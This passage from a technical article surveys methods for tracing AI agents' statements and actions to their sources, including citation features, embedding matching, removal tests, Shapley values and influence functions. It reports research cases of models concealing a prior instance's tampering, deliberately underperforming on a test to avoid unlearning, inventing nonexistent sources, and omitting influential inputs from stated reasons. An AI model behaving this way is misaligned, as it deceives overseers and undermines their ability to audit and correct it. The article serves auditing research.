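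To look for post-rationalisation, they had Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, write cited answers. They took a short phrase from an answer, typically two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), added it to the end of another document and ran the model again. If the citation moved to the altered document, the model was probably matching words. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document came from an unrelated search, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had already cited it for something else.

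Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added a control run without the pasted words. In one of their cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the brief.

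This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions that used Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. The control, which was the original brief without the four words, makes these figures easier to trust. The model was set to make no random choices, and it didn't cite that passage for that claim when given the original brief.

When the altered passage was one that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers. These high rates are weak evidence against the model, because the control rate was 100%, since the researchers had picked passages that the model was already citing. A raw rate such as the earlier 55% is therefore hard to interpret unless it counts only citations for the claim in question.

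Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. One was slightly worse on the set of web pages. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

Khan and Bhuyan offer another interpretation of the result. Once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model that cites the passage is arguably doing what the prompt asked. They haven't checked by hand how often this applies. The rates also measure only how easily a citation moves, and citations that nobody has tampered with may be faithful more or less often than the rates suggest.

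Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked each model to end with a line naming whatever it had relied on. To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer when the suggestion was included, and at most once in the four tries without it.

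Nine of the eleven models named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. A combined score accounts for both kinds of error by averaging the share of influential suggestions that a model named and the share of the others that it left out. Guessing scores 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

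Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own answers after correcting only the last line to match the result of the repeated questions. This raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. Training a model to admit the influence in its reasoning worked much less well, because the model then admitted it there (0.74) but still left it out of the final answer (0.50). Even the successful method gets about one response in six wrong, mostly by confusing agreement with dependence. An accountant would make the same mistake on reading that the purchasing agent chose Supplier B "because Supplier A's plant is closed", when Supplier B was cheaper anyway.

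### Quotations that software copies

Some model providers now build citation into the service. In the feature that Anthropic's *Citations* describes, the developer marks the supplied documents as citable, and the software splits them into sentences. The model writes its answer in pieces, some of which carry pointers to passages in the documents. The software then copies out each cited passage and returns it with its position, which is a character range for plain text or a page number for a PDF.

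In a free-form citation, the model writes the reference and may also write the quotation, so it can get either wrong. With Anthropic's citations, software copies the quoted text from the supplied documents. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers lead to real places in those documents, and Willison notes that a user can confirm that the quoted words came from them. Google's equivalent for web searches is coarser: it links each stretch of the answer to the address and title of a web page, and the reader has to find the passage on that page.

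An exact passage would have helped the pump company in the second version of the purchase. The accountant would have seen "Supplier A's plant is closed until March" next to the reporter's sentence about one of two production halls, and would easily have noticed that the summary was wrong.

The guarantee covers only the pointer. The model selects which passage to cite, so the passage may not support the claim, or may only resemble information the model already had. Anthropic also warns that the model may return a value without a citation, particularly if the prompt requires a strict data format. The feature isn't available in Anthropic's Managed Agents product.

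### Matching a sentence to a stretch of text

An agent that saves a memory or places an order often cites no source. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns sources without asking the model. LMLineage (a different system from MemLineage) receives a copy of what the agent reads and writes, and a separate program looks for the source of every output sentence. In one incident the paper gives as motivation, an assistant deleted business emails after its program had shortened the brief and dropped the instruction not to delete anything, and nobody had an objective way to tell what was missing.

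The method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or sentence. The cosine of two embeddings is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. For example, the memory line contains the words "plant closed until March", and an article contains "fire has shut the plant until March". The similarity figures in this example are invented.

1. **Compare words.** The program computes the cosine between every word of the sentence and every word of each document. "Plant", "until" and "March" match themselves at 1.00, and "closed" matches "shut" at 0.80.

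2. **Find the best window in each document.** A window is a run of consecutive words. Its score is the average best match for the words of the sentence, multiplied by the square root of the window's length:

   score(w) = (average over words t in the sentence of the highest cos(t, u) for any word u in w) × √length(w)

For "shut the plant until March", the average is (1.00 + 0.80 + 1.00 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.95, and the score is 0.95 × √5 = 2.12. The shorter window "plant until March" has no word close to "closed". If the best match for "closed" is 0.40, the average is 0.85 and the score is 0.85 × √3 = 1.47, so the longer window scores higher.

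3. **Compare meanings.** The program computes one embedding for the whole sentence and one for the best window in each document. Say the similarity is 0.81 for the article, 0.78 for the email and 0.22 for the purchasing rules.

4. **Choose a document.** The article has the highest similarity, so the sentence inherits the article's source label.

5. **Adjust the confidence.** An original document starts with a confidence of 1. The program multiplies this by the similarity, which gives the article 0.81, and assigns the remaining 0.19 to the model's own knowledge.

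As written, the formula in step 2 always favours a longer window, because extra words can't lower the average best match and they raise the square root. The search therefore needs a limit on length, and Hou and colleagues assume windows about as long as the sentence.

When the agent reuses a sentence, the earlier confidence in its source is multiplied by the new match score. If a later message matches the memory line at 0.90, the article's share falls to 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.73 and the model's share grows to 0.27, even though the model may have only changed the wording.

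### How often it finds the right kind of source

Hou and colleagues built their test from ten Chinese questions, each with real web pages and an answer from a Qwen model. An LLM proposed a source for each of the 71 sentences in the answers, and a person reviewed the proposals. The researchers then had three other models answer the same questions and scored LMLineage on those answers. They compared it with line matching, which skips the windows and checks each output sentence against every input sentence.

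| Model that wrote the answers | Sentences | Window search | Line matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 63 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| qwen3.8-27b | 65 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The scores are the share of sentences for which the program chose the right type of source: the user's question, the web or the model itself. This is much easier than finding the right page or passage. The labels are for the 71 original sentences, and the researchers don't explain how they applied them to 63, 65 or 70 new ones.

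When they joined the questions into sessions of 3, 10 and 40 turns, with gpt-4o-mini answering, the accuracy was 0.56, 0.55 and 0.63. They describe this as stable, and it doesn't fall as the sessions get longer, but all three figures are below the 0.79 that gpt-4o-mini scored on separate questions.

Line matching is less accurate even though it looks more thorough. Hou and colleagues attribute this to a multiple-comparisons bias. The more candidates a program tries, the more likely one of them is to score well by luck. In a typical case, a web page has 1,000 to 6,000 sentences and a user's question has two or three. If an irrelevant sentence has a one in a thousand chance of scoring above 0.8, the chance that at least one does is about 0.3% for three sentences and about 95% for three thousand (assuming that the scores are independent). The program then attributes to the web page many sentences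 that came from the user or the model.

Window search selects one candidate per document, which should reduce the problem but probably doesn't remove it. The window from a long page is still the best of thousands, while the one from a short question is the best of a handful. A direct test would give both sources the same number of candidates, but the paper doesn't include one.

The remaining errors also occur in the other direction. In a separate trial with ten sessions, the user's question was identified as the source instead of the web page in seven, because answers tend to repeat the words of the question. Hou and colleagues plan to correct for this by taking the type of source into account. They keep line matching as a slower check for when someone disputes a particular source.

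### Similar text and actual sources

LMLineage searches only what the agent received, so it wouldn't identify the unopened notice on Supplier A's website as the source of the memory line. It works only if somebody kept the transcript from January.

Among the texts that the agent did receive, a high similarity score doesn't rule out a difference in meaning. When Hou and colleagues randomly replaced up to 75% of the words in some text, the embedding similarity fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. They present this as a strength, since models paraphrase heavily. It also suggests that the measure would barely distinguish a closed plant from a plant with one closed hall.

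A judge that reads the texts can do better here. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace errors in systems where several agents search, take notes and write a long report. For each sentence, an LLM copies every passage that supports it from the writing agent's input, and a program checks that the passages appear there. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, the writing agent introduced the error. If they do, and the citations are correct, the program moves to the agent that wrote the passages and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

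In AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors that reached the final report began with the agent that assembles it. The agent that takes notes made mistakes in a larger share of its sentences (71% against 31%), but many of its sentences never reached the report. The method's results matched human annotators' judgments on 76% of 50 sentences. In the pump company's case, the method would probably show that a sentence about one hall doesn't support "closed", and trace the error to the step that wrote the summary.

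Asking a judge for every supporting passage also helps when two documents say the same thing. In the worked example, the article scored 0.81 and the email 0.78, and LMLineage dropped the email. If the newspaper retracts its article, the company would conclude that the memory line has lost its only source. The judge would have listed both documents. Neither method shows which of the two the model used, and Hou and colleagues had no independent record of this because their labels come from reading the texts.

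Their confidence figures need the same caution. Stated confidence and actual accuracy differ by about 0.45 on average when the question is which source a sentence came from, and they call the figures uninformative for this. The gap is 0.18 when the question is only whether the sentence came from the input. They also acknowledge that the test is small and entirely in Chinese, and that independent annotators have not yet checked the labels.

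The share assigned to the model's own knowledge is the least reliable part of the result. It is whatever remains after the best match, so it rises when the model paraphrases loosely or draws a conclusion from several documents. For example, the purchasing agent might calculate the cost of 500 seals from the price list and the request, then tell the manager the total. That sentence would match neither text well, so LMLineage would attribute much of it to the model's training, although both numbers the agent used were in the brief.

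## Removing facts to see which ones changed the action

Suppose the pump company saved the article and the email alongside the memory line, and a judge has confirmed what each of them supports. The accountant still can't say why the agent ordered from Supplier B. The line has the same sources and the same place in the brief whether it determined the order, as in the first version of the purchase, or had no effect, as in the second.

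A well-kept record can also distract an auditor from the cause of an action. If an employee had typed the line about the plant's closure into the memory while the plant was open, an auditor who follows the well-sourced facts would overlook that line, even though Supplier A would still lose the order because of it.

People usually ask why an agent did something because they want to change what it does next. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do if its prompt changes. A source record alone isn't enough to make that prediction.

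### Taking out one fact

In the simplest removal test, leave-one-out, the investigator deletes one fact from the brief and compares the agent's actions with and without it. One way is to run the agent repeatedly with each version and count the orders each supplier gets. If the agent chooses Supplier B in 19 of 20 runs with the closure line and in 3 of 20 without it (invented figures), the line made a large difference. The test works on a closed model, as long as somebody kept the brief and can submit an edited copy.

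The other way is to hold the original order fixed and compute the probability that the model would produce it from each brief. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a certain outcome and more negative for less likely ones. A probability of 0.82 gives about −0.2, and 0.05 gives about −3.0. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines the score in this way:

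score(item) = log p(response | whole context) − log p(response | context without the item)

This avoids repeated runs and can detect an effect too small to change the order. But it requires the model's probabilities for a text the investigator supplies. Anyone with the weights can compute these, but vendors of closed models often don't return them.

Agents complicate the test because they reread their own output. Suppose the purchasing agent had read the closure line and noted, "Supplier A can't deliver, so check Supplier B's dates." Deleting the line leaves the note in the brief, and the order stays the same. The investigator has to delete the note as well, or restart the run from the point where the line came in. A record of each text's parents shows which later texts came from the deleted line.

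### Searching a long brief

ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes many facts at a time. As Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe it, the program makes many random selections of the texts in the brief and computes the probability of the original output for each selection. It then fits a linear model to the results:

predicted probability = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here eᵢ is 1 if the selection includes text i and 0 if it doesn't, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is that text's estimated contribution. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and leaves a short list of texts with nonzero weights. That suits a brief of two hundred facts in which three or four matter. The weights are only an approximation, because a sum of separate contributions can't represent a fact that matters only when another is present.

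TracLLM narrows the search in rounds. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, it divides them into ten groups of 20 and scores each group by leave-one-out or another removal method. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats this until five single texts remain. In one test on question answering, it found 89% of the malicious texts that an attack had planted. It also identified the Reddit joke behind the advice from Google's AI search summaries to put glue in pizza sauce. In the early rounds, leave-one-out scores could eliminate two texts that say the same thing if they land in different groups, because removing either group may change little.

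AttriBoT, also from 2024, tests groups of texts before single texts too. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that AttriBoT saves further computation by using a small model in place of the large one.

A low score may mean that the model already knew the fact from training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gives a rule for judging this from AttriBoT's scores. The rule sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. With k items in the context, an item counts as having supplied the response if its share is at least 1/k. Otherwise, the response is attributed to the model's training. Suppose four memory lines score 2.7, 0.1, 0 and 0. The threshold is 0.25, and only the first line passes, with a share of 0.96. The rule's weakness is that the largest share is always at least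 1/k, so some item passes whenever any score is positive. If the scores were 0.0027, 0.0001, 0 and 0, the same line would pass, although removing it would hardly affect the response.

### Estimates from inside the model

A program with access to the model's weights can estimate the effect of every fact at once without removing any. It usually does this with gradients, which measure how much the probability of an output would change if the numbers representing each word shifted slightly. Adding up the gradients for the words in a fact scores the fact. But gradients don't measure the effect of deleting a fact, and Wang, Zou and colleagues found them noisy and less accurate than removal. Attention, which MemLineage can use to weight parents, doesn't measure the effect of deletion either.

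Liu and colleagues improve on plain gradients by explaining one detail of an action at a time, since one action contains several decisions. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain the cancellation, while an earlier message explains the reservation number. Their method takes an action and a question about one detail of it, then writes an alternative action without that detail. For the accountant, the alternative would be to order 500 seals without committing to Supplier B. The method then computes which words in the history most affect the model's preference for the real action over the alternative, and gives extra weight to words related to the question.

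The agent in the main test ran on GPT-4.1, whose weights are closed, so the researchers computed the gradients on small open models instead. Three of these together, with a fourth small model to settle disagreements, chose the right source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which simply read the whole history. But on questions about where a particular value came from, which are closest to tracing a fact, Claude was right 67.7% of the time and the small models 36.5%. In 73.3% of their mistakes on these questions, the small models chose a later repetition of the right information. In one case, they chose the step where the agent reused a ZIP code instead of the step where it first looked the code up.

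| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs with a fact removed | A saved brief and the ability to run the agent |
| Leave-one-out on probabilities, ContextCite, TracLLM | Probabilities for an output that the investigator supplies |
| AttriBoT with a small substitute | The same, from the small model |
| Gradients and attention | The model's weights |
| Liu and colleagues' method | The weights of a small substitute |

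Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change a certain behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But a further check of one of the tools found that its output stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. In a blog post on the same work, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive only.

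### Following an action through a run

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapt removal to agents' runs, where the order of events matters. They divide a run into components, each of which is one message, thought, tool call, tool result or retrieval from memory. A program reveals the components to the model one at a time and, after each, computes the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took. The gain of component i is the change it brings:

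gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i−1)

Here is the calculation for the first version of the purchase, in which Supplier A is cheaper and the action is "order 500 seals from Supplier B". All the log-probabilities in the worked examples are invented.

| Component revealed | Log-probability of the order | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | −8.0 | n/a |
| Manager's request | −3.0 | 5.0 |
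| Three lines from memory | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Price lists | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The manager's request has the largest gain because it explains why there is an order for 500 seals at all. The memory component, which explains the choice of supplier, comes next. The price lists have a slightly negative gain, since they give the agent a reason to choose Supplier A.

The second stage looks for the sentence responsible inside a component with a high gain. It uses two scores, both computed on the run up to and including that component:

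Drop(s) = log p(action | run so far) − log p(action | run so far without s)

Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | run so far)

Drop is a leave-one-out score that measures whether the action needs the sentence. Hold measures how far the sentence can produce the action by itself. Qian and colleagues add the two scores and rank the sentences by the sum. The order in the example with three lines from memory has a log-probability of −0.2 given everything before it.

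| Memory line | Log p without it | Drop | Log p with it alone | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's plant is closed until March | −2.9 | 2.7 | −7.0 | −6.8 | −4.1 |
| Supplier B accepts orders by email | −0.3 | 0.1 | −6.0 | −5.8 | −5.7 |
| Our warehouse shuts at four on Fridays | −0.2 | 0.0 | −9.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |

The closure line ranks first, as it should. The Hold scores are strongly negative because the formula removes everything else, including the manager's request, and text about a closed plant alone gives a model nothing to prompt an order for seals. Hold can also score a sentence higher for sharing words with the action, and the line about emailing Supplier B would have ranked first on Hold alone.

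In the second version of the purchase, the first stage gives the wrong answer. The model reads the closure line before it sees that Supplier B is cheaper, so the line again makes the order much more likely, and the memory component has a gain of 2.8. The price lists then raise the log-probability only from −0.2 to −0.1. But if the investigator removes the closure line from the complete brief, the price lists are enough to keep the order's log-probability at about −0.2. The gain shows how much a component moved the model towards the order when it arrived, not whether the order depended on it. If the program had retrieved the price lists first, they would have had the large gain instead.

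### Evidence for the method

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs by an agent that used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven of the tasks themselves and took one from a public benchmark. The same model computed the scores.

In one run, the agent is a financial adviser instructed to be extremely frugal. The user says they ignored its advice to look for something cheaper and bought an expensive gaming laptop, which helped bring in $800. When the user later asks about a $1,000 office chair, the agent recommends buying it. The user's account of the laptop purchase scores highest of all the components, and the sentence about the $800 scores highest within it. In another run, the agent can't find a report that the user wants turned into a training manual, but it writes the manual anyway and says it found "alternative sources", which didn't exist. The highest score goes to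 the user's request, which had described the report's main findings.

For a numerical test, five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The top-ranked sentence was among these in 0.9375 of cases for Drop and Hold combined, against 0.8125 for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so if there were 16 cases, Drop and Hold succeeded in two more than either alternative. The test covers only the ranking of sentences within components that the first stage had already selected, so the evidence for the gain itself comes from the eight case studies.

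Agreement among the annotators doesn't prove causation either, because they could read the run but couldn't observe what the model would have done without a particular sentence. In the second version of the purchase, five sensible people might well all mark the closure line and be wrong, because a closed plant is an excellent reason to buy elsewhere. Keeping only unanimous choices makes the labels more consistent, but it also favours causes that look obvious to people.

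The gain looks less impressive in larger tests. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, compared it with leave-one-out on 1,349 runs, each with one component labelled as the main cause. The figures are the share of runs in which a method ranked that component first.

| What the agent did | Runs | Gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 409 | 0.621 | 0.372 |
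| Took an unsafe action | 531 | 0.341 | 0.541 |
| Refused an unsafe request | 409 | 0.154 | 0.697 |
| All | 1,349 | 0.369 | 0.537 |

The reversal in the first row is probably due to repetition. When an agent does what the user asked, its later steps tend to restate the request. Removing the original request then changes little, while the gain still credits the request's first appearance. Both methods also did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out's score fell from 0.852 when the cause came immediately before the action to 0.368 when it came earlier.

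On Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the gain ranked the labelled source first for 0.1% to 26% of questions, depending on which small model computed it. Leave-one-out did so for 32% to 45%. Both methods were at a disadvantage because neither received the question that determined the right answer.

These labels have the same weakness as Qian and colleagues', because in both benchmarks language models proposed them and people or other models checked them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs allow other plausible explanations, and Liu and colleagues' reviewers flagged 246 of their 1,396 items for this reason. Liu and colleagues also found that some substitute models matched the labels better than the agent's own model did, even though they often chose different actions. This helps anyone without access to the agent's weights, but it suggests that the labels partly reflect what a reader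 would find relevant, and not only what influenced that particular model's action. Liu and colleagues say that their traces describe the visible history and are not causal accounts of the model's computation.

### Editing a brief and running the agent again

The most convincing explanations of surprising actions come from changing the agent's brief and letting it choose again. *Why did my model do that?*, by Aditya and Gerson, describes a case in which DeepSeek R1 takes an easy mathematics test and must then say whether it noticed anything suspicious. The files include a note in which an earlier instance of the same model admits making the questions easier so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs.

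Aditya and Gerson changed one fact, the author of the note, from an earlier instance of the model to a whistleblowing developer. R1's concealment fell to 7.4% even though the weapons were still there, which suggests that an objection to the weapons doesn't explain most of it. In other models, the same edit at most halved the rate. Aditya and Gerson also tested whether R1 had missed the note's relevance to the question or trusted a note from itself more. When the note said that the earlier instance had tampered for fun, R1 concealed it in only 1 of 86 runs, which suggests that it did recognise the note's relevance. Its reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates for both authors (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that greater trust wasn't the reason either. R1's written reasoning often mentioned being consistent with the earlier instance, and the edit supports the view that this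 was a reason for the concealment.

In another of their cases, R1 appeared to be protecting itself but was mostly confused about its instructions. It deliberately did badly on a test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to make it unlearn its abilities. After edits that made clear the user wasn't asking for a low score, the rate at which it did this fell from 60.5% to 4.2%.

Karvonen and colleagues automate this kind of investigation. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to a prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigating model then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and a separate judge reviews the results. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misread what a short piece of code would do. After the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. In another case, a model invented a file name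 for a tool call because it had been instructed to reply with no other text. Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing. Most of CHIVE's prompts come from ordinary chats, though, and only about 9% involve agents.

Edits can also repair failed runs. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that forms a hypothesis about why a group of agents failed, changes the suspect step, and runs the agents again. On two sets of tasks, this turned 18–28% of the failed runs into successes. It confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses and left the rest unresolved.

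It can be hard to know exactly what an edit changed. Replacing "closed until March" with "open" tests what the agent would do if it believed the plant was open, while deleting the line tests what it would do with no information. The results might differ if, for example, the agent checks with Supplier A when it knows nothing. Aditya and Gerson report that their first attempt at an edit rarely worked as intended, and that they had to read the new runs to see how the model had understood it. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on the same approach, covers six agentic environments. It acknowledges that nobody has an independent record of a model's reasons, and relies on different experiments pointing to the same cause.

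### When either of two facts is enough

Removing one fact at a time can miss facts that influenced the action, even when every run is perfectly measured. Suppose the program had put the original article and email in the brief instead of the summary line, and each reported the whole closure. If the investigator removes either one, the agent still orders from Supplier B because of the other, so neither appears to matter under leave-one-out. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is probably common in agents, since well-sourced facts tend to have several sources.

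Aditya and Gerson found a real case of this. They asked another model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a funding pitch for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only slightly, to 59%. But once the researchers had also removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Anyone who had tested the country only in the original brief would have concluded that it barely mattered.

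The table compares three scores on two invented versions of the purchase. In one, the article or the email alone is enough to make the agent avoid Supplier A. In the other, the agent needs both, perhaps because the article reports the fire but only the email says when the plant will reopen.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the order with neither text | 0.05 | 0.05 |
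| With the article only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| With the email only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| With both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Leave-one-out score for the article** | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| **Sufficiency score for the article** | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Shapley value of the article** | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A sufficiency score measures how probable the order is when the article is the only one of the two in the brief. It detects the article's influence in the first column but not in the second, the reverse of leave-one-out. Wang, Zou and colleagues illustrate the sufficiency score's failure with two texts, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model can't infer from either text alone that Alice is taller than Charlie. Qian and colleagues add Drop and Hold together to try to detect both kinds of fact, but the sum can't show which kind it has detected.

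The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every order in which the texts could enter the brief. If the article enters first in the left-hand column, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, a change of 0.85. If it enters after the email, it adds only 0.05. The average is 0.45. (The gain uses only one order, the one in which things happened.) In general, for a text T in a brief of n texts, the value is

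φ(T) = Σ over R of [ |R|! × (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with T) − v(R) ]

where R runs over every selection of the other texts, |R| is the number of texts in it, and v is the probability of the order with that selection. No influential text in the table gets a score near zero, which is the main attraction. But the article gets 0.45 in the right-hand column too, where the two changes are the same but in the opposite order. A company that has to decide what to do when the newspaper retracts its article needs to know which column it is in, and the Shapley value can't tell it.

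Exact values also require scoring every selection, which is impossible for a long brief, so programs sample random orders. TracLLM averages only the largest changes, for instance the top 20%, because most orders show little about a text. With enough samples, this would raise the article's score to 0.85 in both columns. Both texts would stand out more clearly, but the columns would still look the same.

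The remaining option is to remove groups of facts. Removing the article and the email together lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05, which shows that the order depended on at least one of them. Choosing the group is difficult because a brief with 40 facts has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and removing a large enough group will change almost any action. The methods for matching texts can help by finding texts with the same content, which are natural candidates to remove together. Reasons with different content, such as a closed plant and the competitor's lower price, are harder to find this way.

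Once there are only two candidates, the investigator can run all four briefs in the table to find the answer. For the left-hand column, the investigator should tell the accountant that the order depended on the agent having at least one of the two texts, but not on either one in particular. This explanation is complete even though it doesn't name a single cause.

### A benchmark that would test the whole chain

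Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks or datasets in 25 entries and found none that evaluates the complete provenance chain. They reached this finding by applying a fixed rule to their own ratings of each entry, without an independent second coder. Their search covered only works connected by citations to fifteen starting points. The benchmarks by Chen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues come closer than most to evaluating the full chain because they label intermediate steps as well as a source, but their answers still come from reading the run.

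A complete benchmark would have to trace a fact from the source record to the memory line and then to the action, using a suitable method to establish each link. For the pump company, it would begin in January with the article, the email and the unopened website notice. The software would record what the model read when it wrote the line. Researchers would then repeat that step without the article, without the email and without both to see which the wording depended on. Several judges would separately decide whether each text supports the line, and the published benchmark would include how often they agreed.

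For the order in February, the researchers would run the agent many times on the full brief and on copies with one fact or a pair of facts removed. CHIVE's rule for true and false claims would be a reasonable way to label the results. It counts an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, counts it as having none if the change is at most 15 points, and leaves out edits in between. The labels would apply only to the model tested, so each new model would need new runs.

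The benchmark should include cases that distinguish between methods: a true statement that had no effect on the order, a false one that determined it, two sources that were each enough to produce it, and a fact that the agent had copied into its own notes. Each method would receive separate scores for finding a fact's source, judging whether the source supports the fact, and identifying which facts influenced the action. Finally, the researchers would correct whatever the method identified as the cause, run the agent again, and check whether it ordered from Supplier A.

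## How tracing a fact to the training corpus differs

Most of the facts an agent relies on aren't in its brief. The pump company's purchasing rules don't define a seal or state that a burnt-out factory can't make one. The model learned such things in training, and it can learn news about a supplier the same way. Suppose the company switches its agent to a newer model the following year, and the new model's training data includes the January article about the fire. Supplier A reopened long ago and is still cheaper, and nothing in the agent's memory mentions a closure. But the agent orders from Supplier B and tells the manager that Supplier A's plant is closed until March.

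The complete log of this run contains only a request, a set of rules and two price lists, none of which is the source of the statement. LMLineage would attribute the statement to the model's own knowledge, but it couldn't identify a source document. To find one, an investigator has to search the training corpus, which is all the text the model learned from.

### Stating a fact and making it more likely

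Suppose the corpus contains two documents about Supplier A. One is the article, which says "fire has shut the plant until March", and the other is an unrelated holiday notice from an earlier winter, which says "Supplier A's plant is closed until 3 January". An investigator with unlimited money retrains the model twice, leaving out one document each time, and measures how likely it is to complete "Supplier A's plant is" with "closed until March". The probabilities in this example are invented.

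| Training corpus | Probability of "closed until March" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.40 |
| Without the article | 0.37 |
| Without the holiday notice | 0.22 |

Removing the article changes little because several other newspapers reported the fire. Removing the notice has a larger effect because the model learned from it to follow "Supplier A's plant is" with "closed until". The notice therefore did more to make the model state the fact, although the article is the document that states it. The article is needed to check whether the claim was ever true, but stopping the model from making the claim would require removing the notice, and probably all the reports of the fire as well.

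An investigator can delete a line from a brief and rerun the agent in seconds, but nobody can retrain a large model once per document. Practical methods therefore either estimate a document's effect or search for matching text without determining its effect.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the model's loss on a query q would change if a training example z had counted slightly more in training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a text, so a lower loss means a likelier text. Here q is "Supplier A's plant is closed until March" and z is any document in the corpus. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the estimate as

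influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L(q) and L(z) are the model's losses on the query and on the training example.
- ∇L is the gradient of a loss, a list with one number for each of the model's weights. Each number measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
- ᵀ tells the reader to multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the products.
- H is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry measures how much the gradient for one weight changes when another weight moves, averaged over the training data.
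- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. It converts the push that z gives the weights into the distance they actually move.

The derivation of the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the average gradient is zero. Giving z a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient. The model's weights then shift by Δ until the gradient change from curvature, HΔ, cancels this addition. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z). The loss on q changes by ∇L(q)ᵀΔ, and dividing this change by ε gives the influence.

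A toy model with two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Let ∇L(q) be (2, 1) and ∇L(z) be (1, −1), and let H have 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then H⁻¹∇L(z) is (0.25, −2), the product with ∇L(q) is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the influence is +1.5. Giving z more weight would raise the loss and make the statement less likely. Without the Hessian, the product is 2 − 1 = 1 and the influence is −1, which has the wrong sign. (Some papers drop the minus sign, so that a high score marks a document that made the text more likely.)

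For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take four billion gigabytes, and it would also have to be inverted, so every practical method uses a substitute. The crudest method leaves out the Hessian and only compares gradients. TrackStar, a method from 2025, estimates the curvature from how compressed gradients vary together across many examples. K-FAC builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, and EK-FAC refines K-FAC.

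The argument above also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and developers rarely train neural networks that far. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the usual fixes make the formula computable but move its result further from the actual effect of leaving a document out of training.

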